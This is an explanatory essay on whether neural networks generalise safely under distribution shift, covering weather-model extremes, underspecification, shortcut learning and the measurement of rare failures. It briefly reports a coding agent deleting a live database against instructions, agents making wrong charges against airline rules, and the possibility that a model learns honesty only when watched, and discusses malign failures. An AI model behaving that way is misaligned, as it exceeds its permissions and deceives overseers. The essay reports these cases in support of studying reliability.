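# Whether neural networks generalise safely under distribution shift, and the case for broader training data

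## What distribution shift is, and what safe generalisation would require

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Almost every system in use undergoes some shift, if only because customers change their habits and camera lenses age. Neural networks, which now forecast the weather, steer cars and answer questions, tend to cope with small shifts but can fail badly on large ones. Average accuracy is little help in predicting such failures. Whether people can rely on these networks when a single error could kill someone depends on what training does to a network and what data it is trained on.

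In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather six hours at a time. They removed samples with strong tropical cyclones, roughly Category 3 and above on the five-step scale, from its 1979 to 2015 training data, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The network forecast ordinary weather about as well as a version trained on the full record, but it failed on the Category 5 storms and always underestimated their strength. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, its forecasts of central pressure, which falls as a storm strengthens, never dropped below 980 hectopascals, close to the minimum of 988 in its tropical training data. The real storm's pressure fell below 970. A forecaster reading the output would have prepared for a moderate Category 3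 storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. A control version, trained with the strong cyclones kept and as many samples removed at random, forecast the storms fairly well, so the smaller dataset did not cause the failure.

Newer networks do better on extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that networks which output a range of possible forecasts beat the leading European physics-based system on record-breaking heat in every region they examined. They attribute many earlier reports of weakness to unsuitable comparisons between single-valued forecasts. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report more mixed results for cyclones. The best network located about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 better than the physics-based system did, but it still underestimated their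 peak winds. Neither result contradicts the deletion experiment, because the newer networks had violent storms in their training data, and a record temperature in one place may be common in another.

### Training, testing and the assumption that joins them

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". A loss function measures how far that output is from the right answer. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the average loss over many examples with known answers. Developers usually hold some examples back as test data and measure the network's accuracy on them afterwards. If the network does well on them, it has generalised, at least to new examples similar to those it was trained on.

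Inferring good performance in use from a good test score relies on the assumption that new inputs will be like the old ones. Formally, the assumption is that the training examples, the test examples and the inputs met in use are independent draws from one distribution, meaning a population of inputs and answers in which each pairing has a fixed probability. (The usual abbreviation is IID, for "independent and identically distributed".) The training distribution is the population from which the training examples come. When the inputs met in use come from a different distribution, the test score no longer measures performance in use.

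*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example of distribution shift. A start-up wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had blood from patients but little from healthy men of the same age, so it collected healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and testing it on held-out samples from the same collection would have shown similar accuracy. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Those differences would largely disappear among real patients, so the classifier would lose much of its accuracy.

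The textbook sorts shifts by which part of the distribution moves. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the right answer:

- **Covariate shift** changes the inputs, *p*(*x*), while the right answer for any given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. A network learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons.
- **Label shift** changes how often each answer occurs, *p*(*y*), while the inputs that go with each answer, *p*(*x*|*y*), stay the same. A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change.
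- **Concept shift** changes the relation between input and answer, *p*(*y*|*x*). The same fizzy drink has different names in different parts of the United States.

Deploying a model can itself cause a shift. If a bank's model associates Oxford shoes with loan repayment, and the bank lends on that basis, applicants will soon start wearing Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy.

No method can protect against every conceivable shift. Suppose the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats are now called dogs. Neither the old data nor the new inputs could reveal the change. Any promise about behaviour under shift must therefore state which shifts it covers. A standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. This works when every kind of input found in use also occurs in training, but in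 different proportions. If an input has zero probability in training, its weight is infinite and there are no training examples to apply it to. Sun and colleagues make the same point about storms, noting that heavier weights help with rare events only if the record contains them.

### How far out, and in which direction

Researchers call inputs that are rare or absent in the training distribution "out-of-distribution", or OOD. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd (2026) argues that the two-way division this label suggests is too coarse to predict anything useful. Herd spent about two decades in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of the brain, and one of its projects taught a network to recognise everyday objects. Herd illustrates the argument with a fork on a map where the training data form an island.

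Photographs of the training forks from held-out angles are safely on land. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from familiar angles, is near the shore. It is only just OOD, and Herd thinks most evaluations of AI systems test about this much novelty. If the training forks had three or five tines, a test fork with four is in a lake, surrounded by training data but not close to any of it in number of tines. If training covered three to five tines, a test fork with two or six is in a bay, because its material, shape and lighting are familiar but its number of tines is outside the trained range. Herd expects networks to get these wrong quite often, and concedes that people might hesitate too. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below, through a glass table and against the light, is far out to sea.

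For real data, whether a new input has training data on both sides is a poor test of how difficult it will be for a network. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines "inside" as inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. It shows that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull, so by this definition networks are almost always extrapolating, even when they work well. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) replies that most test inputs do fall inside the hull in the network's last internal layer. Even there, closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Distance from the training data therefore matters, but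 it is distance in the network's own representation of the input, which nobody can work out from visible features such as lighting angle.

The difficulty is worse for language. A commenter on Herd's essay argued that the idea of a distribution makes good sense for functions of real numbers but much less for long sequences of words, and said that two years of asking researchers had produced no good account of where a distribution's edges lie. The commenter thought that measuring how surprising a text is to the model would be circular, since it only relabels unfamiliar text as unfamiliar. They also couldn't see which "dimensions" a broader training set should extend, or how anyone could fill so vast a space without spreading the examples too thin. Herd replied, "I don't know, and I don't think anyone else does either". Herd does think language models represent abstract qualities such as honesty,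 but adds that a model might equally have learned a narrower quality, honesty when someone can check, and that training could reinforce that one instead.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) gives rough measures of the shift between real chatbot requests from different months, groups of users and places. On one statistical measure of overlap, where lower values mean more shift, requests from different periods averaged 0.54 and requests from different places 0.05. Small language models fine-tuned on one setting and tested in another lost an average of 73% of comparisons against models fine-tuned on data from the test setting. This shows that shift matters but not how much harm it does, because a lost comparison may mean only a slightly worse answer.

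Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked inside the model instead, using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into recurring features. They first tested a small model whose training stories contained no typing errors. As they added errors to more of the words in its input, the number of active features rose almost linearly, to nearly 30% above normal when every word contained an error. In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger general-purpose model, errors in 5% of the words of exam questions cut accuracy from 66.7% to 51%, and the number of active features also rose. This partly answers the charge of circularity, because an internal measure of unfamiliarity that rises as accuracy falls is at least informative. However, it measures only the degree of shift, not Herd's directions, and a typing error is a much simpler novelty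 than an unfamiliar moral decision.

### What "safe" adds to "accurate"

Accuracy counts errors, so a wrong forecast of drizzle lowers it about as much as a missed hurricane. Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors start from the consequences of errors. The US aviation regulator, for example, aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, and defines safety as bounded harm even when failures occur. Its motivating cases include a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, which an average success rate would record as one failed task.

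Rabanser and colleagues' safety score shows why it is hard to measure safety with a single number. The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity of violations, where severity runs from 0.25 (low) to 1 (high). An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks, though most people would much prefer the second. Because they recognise that averaging can hide this difference, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. This is a practical problem for agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes their failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

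Safe generalisation means that the harm from a network's errors stays below a tolerable level across the inputs it may realistically receive, including those that are rare in the training distribution or missing from it. A network can meet this standard without being accurate everywhere. For example, a neural storm forecaster that switched to a physics-based model whenever a cyclone differed too much from its training data would be safer than FourCastNet was in the deletion experiment, even though the network's own cyclone forecasts would be no more accurate.

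Many uses do not need so strict a standard. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, argues that shift is manageable when each decision matters little. Performance drops for a while after the inputs change, but developers keep retraining on the new data and the errors made in the meantime do little total harm, so good average performance is enough. The argument is informal for neural networks, because the relevant theorems mostly do not apply to them. It seems right for film recommendations, but it plainly fails where one mistake can be irreversible.

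### Incompetence and wrong aims

In 2018, Christiano had also divided failures into benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs poorly; it may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. In a malign failure, the system still acts competently, but towards an aim nobody intended. The word "benign" is misleading, because FourCastNet's missed hurricane counts as benign however many people the error might have harmed. Christiano thought benign failures were impossible to eliminate in the worst case. Malign failures seemed to him less likely and perhaps entirely avoidable, but a worse kind of failure, because the system consistently works against human interests and can cause a disaster without any outside danger.

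The border between incompetence and skilled pursuit of the wrong goal is blurred, as Christiano acknowledged. A system might predict what people want and then search very thoroughly for the plan that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is ordinary incompetence, but the search turns it into the skilled pursuit of something people do not want.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to this division. They gave language models the same questions and coding tasks many times and split the error into bias, a consistent lean towards a particular wrong result, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, in a noisier trend, less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues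 conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is only limited reassurance about malign failures, because bias is a poor measure of whether a model has a wrong aim. FourCastNet has no aims, yet it consistently underestimated great storms. Exam questions and software repairs also give a model few occasions on which a wrong aim would show.

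### Two questions

One question is whether ordinary training, which lowers the average loss on whatever data developers have, also makes networks safe under distribution shift. The other is whether broader training data would make them safe, as Herd hopes for the safety training of language models.

The cyclone experiment bears on both. When FourCastNet was trained without strong tropical cyclones, it could not extrapolate to them from weak ones. Sun and colleagues also trained versions that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean, and these did much better there. The version without strong storms from the Western Pacific forecast strengthening for all 13 Category 5 storms it was tested on in that ocean, and for 3 of them it performed about as well as the version trained on the full record. It had generalised from Atlantic hurricanes and other distant storms. The low-pressure storms of the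 middle latitudes have central pressures just as deep but are driven by different physics, and having them in the training data all along did not help.

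## Why a low average loss does not bound the worst error

The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones had a low average loss on its training data. Its errors on strong cyclones could not raise that average, because the data contained none. Simple algebra shows how general this problem is.

### From the average to the worst case

Write ℓ(*x*) for a network's loss on the input *x*: zero if its output is right, positive if it is wrong. If inputs occur with probabilities *p*(*x*), the expected loss is

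*L*(*p*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ℓ(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*.

Nobody can compute this sum, because nobody has every input. Developers estimate it from *n* training examples:

(1/*n*) × [ℓ(*x*₁) + ℓ(*x*₂) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ)].

Training lowers this estimate. The worst-case error over a set of inputs *X* ignores how common each input is:

*W* = max ℓ(*x*), over every *x* in *X*.

Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* that learning from examples cannot in general minimise *W* unless the examples include every possible input with its answer. A finite set of examples does not determine the answer for any other input.

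Now suppose that inputs in use come from a different distribution *q*, while the right answer to each input stays the same. Multiplying and dividing by *p*(*x*) gives

*L*(*q*) = Σ *q*(*x*) ℓ(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] ℓ(*x*) ≤ *M* × *L*(*p*),

where *M* is the largest value of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). The last step needs only a loss that is never negative. If no input is more than twice as common in use as in training, the expected loss at most doubles, which is a real guarantee. But *M* can be any size. Where *p*(*x*) is zero and *q*(*x*) is not, *M* is infinite and the bound sets no limit at all. The Category 5 storms were in that position.

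Suppose a driving network fails whenever a scene contains an overturned lorry, and each failure has a loss of 1. If such scenes make up one in a million training inputs, the failure adds 0.000001 to the average training loss. Cutting the error rate on everything else from 1% to 0.999% would lower that loss ten times as much as fixing the failure. A training set of a million examples also has about a 37% chance of containing no overturned lorry, in which case the loss measured on it does not reflect the failure at all. If the scenes make up one in a hundred inputs in use, the failure adds 0.01 to the average loss there, ten thousand times as much as in training.

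Software engineers used the same arithmetic long before neural networks were common. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes a program's failure probability as the total frequency, in one user's work, of the inputs that trigger a failure, so two people running identical software can have very different failure rates. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten times as many. Leaving the rare faults alone makes sense only while the pattern of use stays the same. If a shift makes the triggering input a thousand times more common, a fault that caused a failure once in 5,000 years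 will cause one every five years.

Loukas and colleagues also give a bound that holds even when *p*(*x*) is zero for some inputs. If the loss cannot exceed 1, then *L*(*q*) is at most *L*(*p*) plus the sum of |*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)| over all inputs. This is somewhat reassuring when the new inputs are few, but the network could still be wrong on every one of them.

Both bounds are upper limits on the error, and networks often do much better. FourCastNet, for example, forecast Pacific storms partly from what it had learned about Atlantic ones. How much better a network does depends on which function it happened to learn in training.

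### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many different networks with almost the same expected loss on the training distribution. Even if those networks behave differently on other distributions, which one training returns depends on something arbitrary rather than on the training objective.

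Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.4 a day with ten days of infectiousness gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.8 with two days. Early case counts are not enough to distinguish the two, although they imply very different epidemics. In the simulations, models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on the value of *D* at which the fitting started.

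The same thing happens in image recognition. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the initial parameters. On ordinary test images their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary images gave little indication of which copies would do better on the pixelated ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images, but on 51% of a set showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

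Pixelation reduced every copy's accuracy by far more than the gap between the best and worst copies, so most of the damage came from something the copies shared. D'Amour and colleagues regard the spread as a conservative measure, since changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of equally good networks. Using a larger network and much more training data raised the average without reliably narrowing the spread. The larger network averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, with a spread of only 0.8 points, but on images with reduced contrast its spread was 1.9 points, against 0.8 for the smaller network.

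Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, trained with different random seeds, performed similarly on photographs from the types of camera in their training data. On a type absent from that data, their accuracy varied more, and two copies differed markedly in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes. A clinic with that camera would have had a better or worse network depending on the seed.

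Some failures under shift have a different cause. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Ink did predict cancer in the training data, so the best network for those data would use it, and better optimisation would not help. When the training process is underspecified, by contrast, a network that ignores the misleading feature may score just as well. Extra data or an added constraint could then select that network without lowering ordinary accuracy, if developers know which behaviour to test for.

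### How many nines

Alyssa Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) used the gap between average and worst-case performance to explain why self-driving cars had lagged behind language and image models. (Commercial driverless taxi services, which already existed on a small scale, have since expanded.) Benchmarks reward a good average, whereas driving and surgery require catastrophic errors to be extremely rare. Engineers count such reliability in nines, so that 99.9% is three nines. Vance made rough estimates for several tasks:

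| Task | Basis of the estimate | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Best networks reading handwritten digits | About 99.9% on MNIST, a standard test | 1 in 1,000 |
| Text generators from Redwood Research, a group studying worst-case performance | 99.997% reliability | 1 in 33,000 |
| Cosmetic surgeons | One death per 300,000 operations, with 200 chances each to kill the patient | 1 in 60 million |
| Airline pilots | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights a year, with 100 chances each | About 1 in a billion |
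| McDonald's staff not shouting racial abuse | About ten incidents a year among 70 million customers a day | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| US drivers | One death per 100 million miles, with 100 decisions a mile | 1 in 10 billion |

Vance thought future AI would reach these levels, but that each extra nine of reliability would typically take another round of engineering. Commercial pressure might then produce systems that are almost always safe but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

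Commenters disputed the denominators used to calculate the failure rates. One wrote that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, because another decision can easily correct most wrong ones. This objection weakens the estimate but does not overturn it. If drivers made one critical decision a mile, they would fail once in 100 million decisions, still about 3,000 times less often than Redwood's models. If they made one every 100 miles, they would fail about 30 times less often.

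A more serious objection is that the table compares different things. A misread digit is a wrong output, while a road death ends a chain of events that many people and devices could have interrupted. Commenters pointed out that drivers slow down when they see something they don't understand, that institutions catch individual mistakes, and that road engineers and surgeons spent decades making human errors less deadly. On this view, the reliability figures for human activities describe whole systems, and a network inside such a system could have a much higher error rate than one in 10 billion.

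Looking again helps only when errors are scattered. A car that misreads an overturned lorry in one video frame can recover in the next, but not if it misreads every overturned lorry. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that language models' rare failures tend to be of this repeatable kind. They took school arithmetic problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In one of these failures, it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Taking the majority of the model's repeated answers removed the random mistakes but left the systematic ones. We should expect systematic mistakes under distribution shift, because a whole kind of input is new.

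Another reply to Vance was that 99.9% on MNIST is practically 100%, because some of the remaining digits are illegible or mislabelled. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on language models in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by cleaning parts of 15 older benchmarks. In most of these benchmarks, bad questions or wrong answer keys accounted for more than half the apparent failures. Real failures remained, and on most tasks none of the models, which dated from January 2025, scored 100%. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Blaming the last few per cent of errors on bad labels had hidden such patterns. Researchers tend to retire a benchmark once scores reach 90 to 95%, so developers have little incentive to remove the last errors.

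One commenter suggested that existing networks could reach six or seven nines of accuracy on MNIST by answering "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of digits. Another doubted that anyone could get a network to do this meaningfully, then conceded the point for MNIST but not for harder tasks. They disagreed about whether a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

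Rabanser and colleagues measured this and other aspects of reliability in AI agents. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 165 tasks in GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced faults into the software tools and asked the agents how confident they were.

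Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. An overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents usually coped with tool faults such as timeouts, but on GAIA several did much worse when instructions were reworded. Recent models became better at estimating their overall success rate. But on the customer-service tasks, most models' confidence predicted which tasks they would fail no better than chance, and only two recent Claude models did modestly better. For agents, the doubter in the exchange about "I don't know" was therefore mostly right. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than earlier ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breaches.

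Part of the lag comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. An agent that completes a task in a fraction *s* of its attempts scores (2*s* − 1)² on that task. It scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from never completing a hard task to completing it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0, though most users would welcome the change. The definition separates reliability from capability, as the researchers intended, but an agent's score can stay flat even when it fails less often. The rewording and confidence results do not have this problem, but they cover only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, so they are suggestive evidence about agents in general.

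Models with nearly the same high accuracy can also have very different failure rates. On one of the arithmetic problems, Kim and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another small model, on 0.061%. Both models were more than 99.9% accurate on this problem, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed about 2.4 times as often.

### The cost of measuring rare failures

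Showing that failures are very rare takes a very large number of trials. If a system fails with probability *r* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million trials without a failure, which is nearly a year of testing at one trial a second. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million trials. By Vance's figure for drivers, showing that a car kills people no more often than humans do would take some 300 million miles without a death.

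These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the system does not change. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations can carry far less information than 2,000 independent ones, and that changing the software can invalidate earlier evidence. Under distribution shift, a system that fails on one input in ten million during testing could fail on one in a thousand in use, if the inputs that cause failure are ten thousand times more common there.

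Rare errors matter in practice because popular systems handle so many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

Several recent methods estimate small probabilities from fewer trials. Importance sampling tests failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in use, then corrects for the difference. If a kind of input is a thousand times as common in the test as in use, each failure on it counts as one-thousandth of a failure. Kim and colleagues had a program learn from early failures which inputs to test more. For equally precise results, plain sampling needed 156 times as many runs in the best case and 4 to 16 times as many in others. The correction is accurate on average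 only if the test can reach every input that causes failures, so the researchers always mixed in some ordinary sampling. They also left out problems on which a model failed too rarely for them to check the estimate.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the others.

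Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event without a second, failure-prone model. They start many answers at once and give each an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, they group the unfinished answers by the model's internal activity, copy answers in sparse groups and remove some from crowded ones, adjusting the shares so that each group's total stays the same. This puts more computing into answers that may lead to the rare event. The estimate is the sum of the shares of the finished answers that reach it. The estimate is right on average however they choose the groups, but good groups make it much less noisy.

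A related approach estimates a tiny probability by breaking it into a chain of larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find the inputs that produce the most extreme behaviour, generate more inputs like them, and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, four rounds reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. Their inputs came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they state that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

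Extrapolation takes even less compute. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, estimated the probability that each test request would produce a given bad behaviour. The researchers fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to predict the highest among a much larger number of requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the requests in use come from the same distribution as the test requests, so it accounts for a larger number of requests but not for a change in their distribution.

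Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that existing estimators can return zero or be systematically biased for the rarest events, where they matter most. An estimate of zero would be falsely reassuring. Even an accurate estimate applies only to a stated distribution of inputs, so these methods make it easier to measure *L*(*p*) very precisely but don't show what *L*(*q*) will be.

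### Between the average and the worst case

Loukas and colleagues look for a promise stronger than a good average on one distribution and weaker than no errors anywhere. They require a good average on every distribution that is diverse enough, and measure diversity by entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Let *u* be the uniform distribution, which spreads its probability evenly over the whole domain and so has the highest possible entropy, *H*(*u*). Their "distributionally diverse risk" is

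*R*(γ) = max *L*(*q*), over every *q* on the domain with *H*(*q*) ≥ *H*(*u*) − γ.

γ limits how concentrated *q* may be. With γ = 0, *q* must be uniform. A distribution spread evenly over 37% of the domain has a gap of 1, and one spread evenly over 1% has a gap of 4.6. As γ grows without limit, *q* can concentrate around the worst input, and *R* approaches the worst-case error.

For a loss that counts each error as 1, Loukas and colleagues prove that training on the uniform distribution gives the smallest guaranteed *R* for every γ. Suppose a network errs on 1% of its training distribution. Those errors cover 1% of the domain if training was uniform, but if training was sparse in some large region, they could cover that whole region, and a fairly diverse *q* could fall mostly inside it. Loukas and colleagues assume that training reaches the same error rate on any distribution, and they don't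 account for how a network's design affects what it learns or for the difficulty of learning from limited samples. The result also matters less when developers know something about the inputs the network will receive, as they usually do.

The guarantee can be weak even when the average error is low. If ε is the error rate under uniform inputs, the worst error rate within the permitted gap, *R*(γ), is at most (γ + ln 2)/ln(1/ε), or ε + √(γ/2) if that is smaller. With ε at one in a thousand and γ = 1, the limit is about 24.5%. A permitted distribution can come close to this limit, reaching about 22%, by giving extra weight to the inputs the network gets wrong. Once ε reaches *e*^(−γ), a permitted distribution can consist entirely of those inputs.

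This condition is very hard to meet when inputs have many dimensions. If inputs have 100 independent features and the network is used on only half the range of each, keeping *R* below 1 requires an error rate of less than about one in 10³⁰ on uniformly distributed inputs. Loukas and colleagues conclude that robustness to every diverse shift is realistic only when γ stays small.

Their experiments started with two-dimensional artificial data, for which they could construct nearly the worst permitted test distribution. Networks trained on more widely spread data had lower *R*, as the theory predicts. When the training data were uneven, giving more weight to examples from sparse regions also helped, even after they enlarged the dataset.

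On real images, they first had to estimate how densely the training data covered each region, using a pretrained network's internal representation of the images. With this reweighting, a classifier of animals in wildlife photographs did better on cameras it had not seen. A score that counts rare and common species equally rose from 31.0 to 35.5 in the best version, but only to 31.5 in the simplest. On ColoredMNIST, a two-way digit task in which colour predicts the answer in training but the opposite answer in the hardest test group, accuracy in that group rose from 10% to 37%. Reweighting contributed only part of this gain, which also depended on a compressed representation of the images and a rule that favoured networks whose parameters had moved least from their starting values. The 37% result varied widely between runs and was below the 50% expected from random guessing. The reversal of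 colour also breaks the theory's assumption that the right answer to each input stays fixed.

The method depends on a good density estimate, and on some datasets the estimate was too poor for reweighting to help. Reweighting brought little or no improvement when the task was to predict wealth in unseen countries from satellite images. Many of those images lay outside the region the training data covered, so there were no similar training examples to give more weight to.

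## How networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, and whether they can tell

A bound on the average loss does not establish what a network will output when an input differs from its training data. The output depends on which features the network learned to rely on, and on what determines its output when those features are missing.

### How training settles on a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way, but did no better than guessing once position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the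 training pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule the network learned, and nothing in the data indicates that shape is the intended one.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, helps explain which rule a network learns. It moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves it further where the loss falls more steeply. Suppose a network is learning to tell whether photographs contain cows, and nearly all the cows stand on grass. Let *m* be the network's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The usual loss for a two-way choice is ln(1 + *e*^(−*m*)). The steepness of this curve, 1/(1 + *e*^*m*), scales each photograph's effect on the parameters.

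At the start, *m* is 0 and every photograph pushes with a strength of 0.5. Green texture is easy to detect, so a few small parameter changes raise *m* on almost every photograph. Detecting a cow's shape from any angle takes many coordinated changes, so the network learns it more slowly. Once the grass alone has raised *m* to 5, the push is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker than at the start, and the half-formed shape detector hardly improves. Training can therefore end with a tiny loss even though the network mostly detects grass.

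The grass rule misclassifies a cow on a beach by the same margin by which it gets an ordinary photograph right. The beach photograph produces a gradient of 0.993, about 150 times that of the ordinary one. A few such photographs can restore the pressure to learn shape, although a large network may memorise them instead.

Researchers already called this process gradient starvation when *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined it formally and proved that it occurs in a simplified case. Let *s*₁ be the strength of the dominant feature and *z*₂ the trained network's response to a weaker one. Then d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) < 0, so strengthening the dominant feature makes the network respond less to the weaker one. The proof covers two-way classification with two overlapping features, in networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters. The paper also discusses a thought experiment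 about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book perfectly by using only the arrows, which leaves almost no gradient for learning chess.

*Gradient Starvation* includes experiments on ColoredMNIST, the digit task with misleading colours. An ordinarily trained network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% when the link between colour and answer was reversed. Penalising large outputs, which keeps one feature from reducing the gradient to almost nothing, raised the score on the reversed colours to 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits scored 73%. The penalised network had still learned colour, and it did as badly as the ordinary one on coloured images with the digits removed, but it had also learned shape.

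The researchers tuned the penalty on the reversed test data, which developers would not normally have. Starvation is also only part of the explanation. Colour gave the right answer for 80 to 90% of the training images, while shape could give it for at most 75% because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The best network for those data would therefore use colour, just as the best skin-cancer classifier would use surgical ink.

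### Shortcuts in hospitals and in language

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much a shortcut can inflate a test score. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each neural network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on NIH X-rays scored 0.750 on new NIH X-rays and 0.695 on Mount Sinai's. One trained on Mount Sinai's X-rays scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH. Both scored lower in Indiana, but it had only 39 pneumonia cases, so those drops could have been due to chance.

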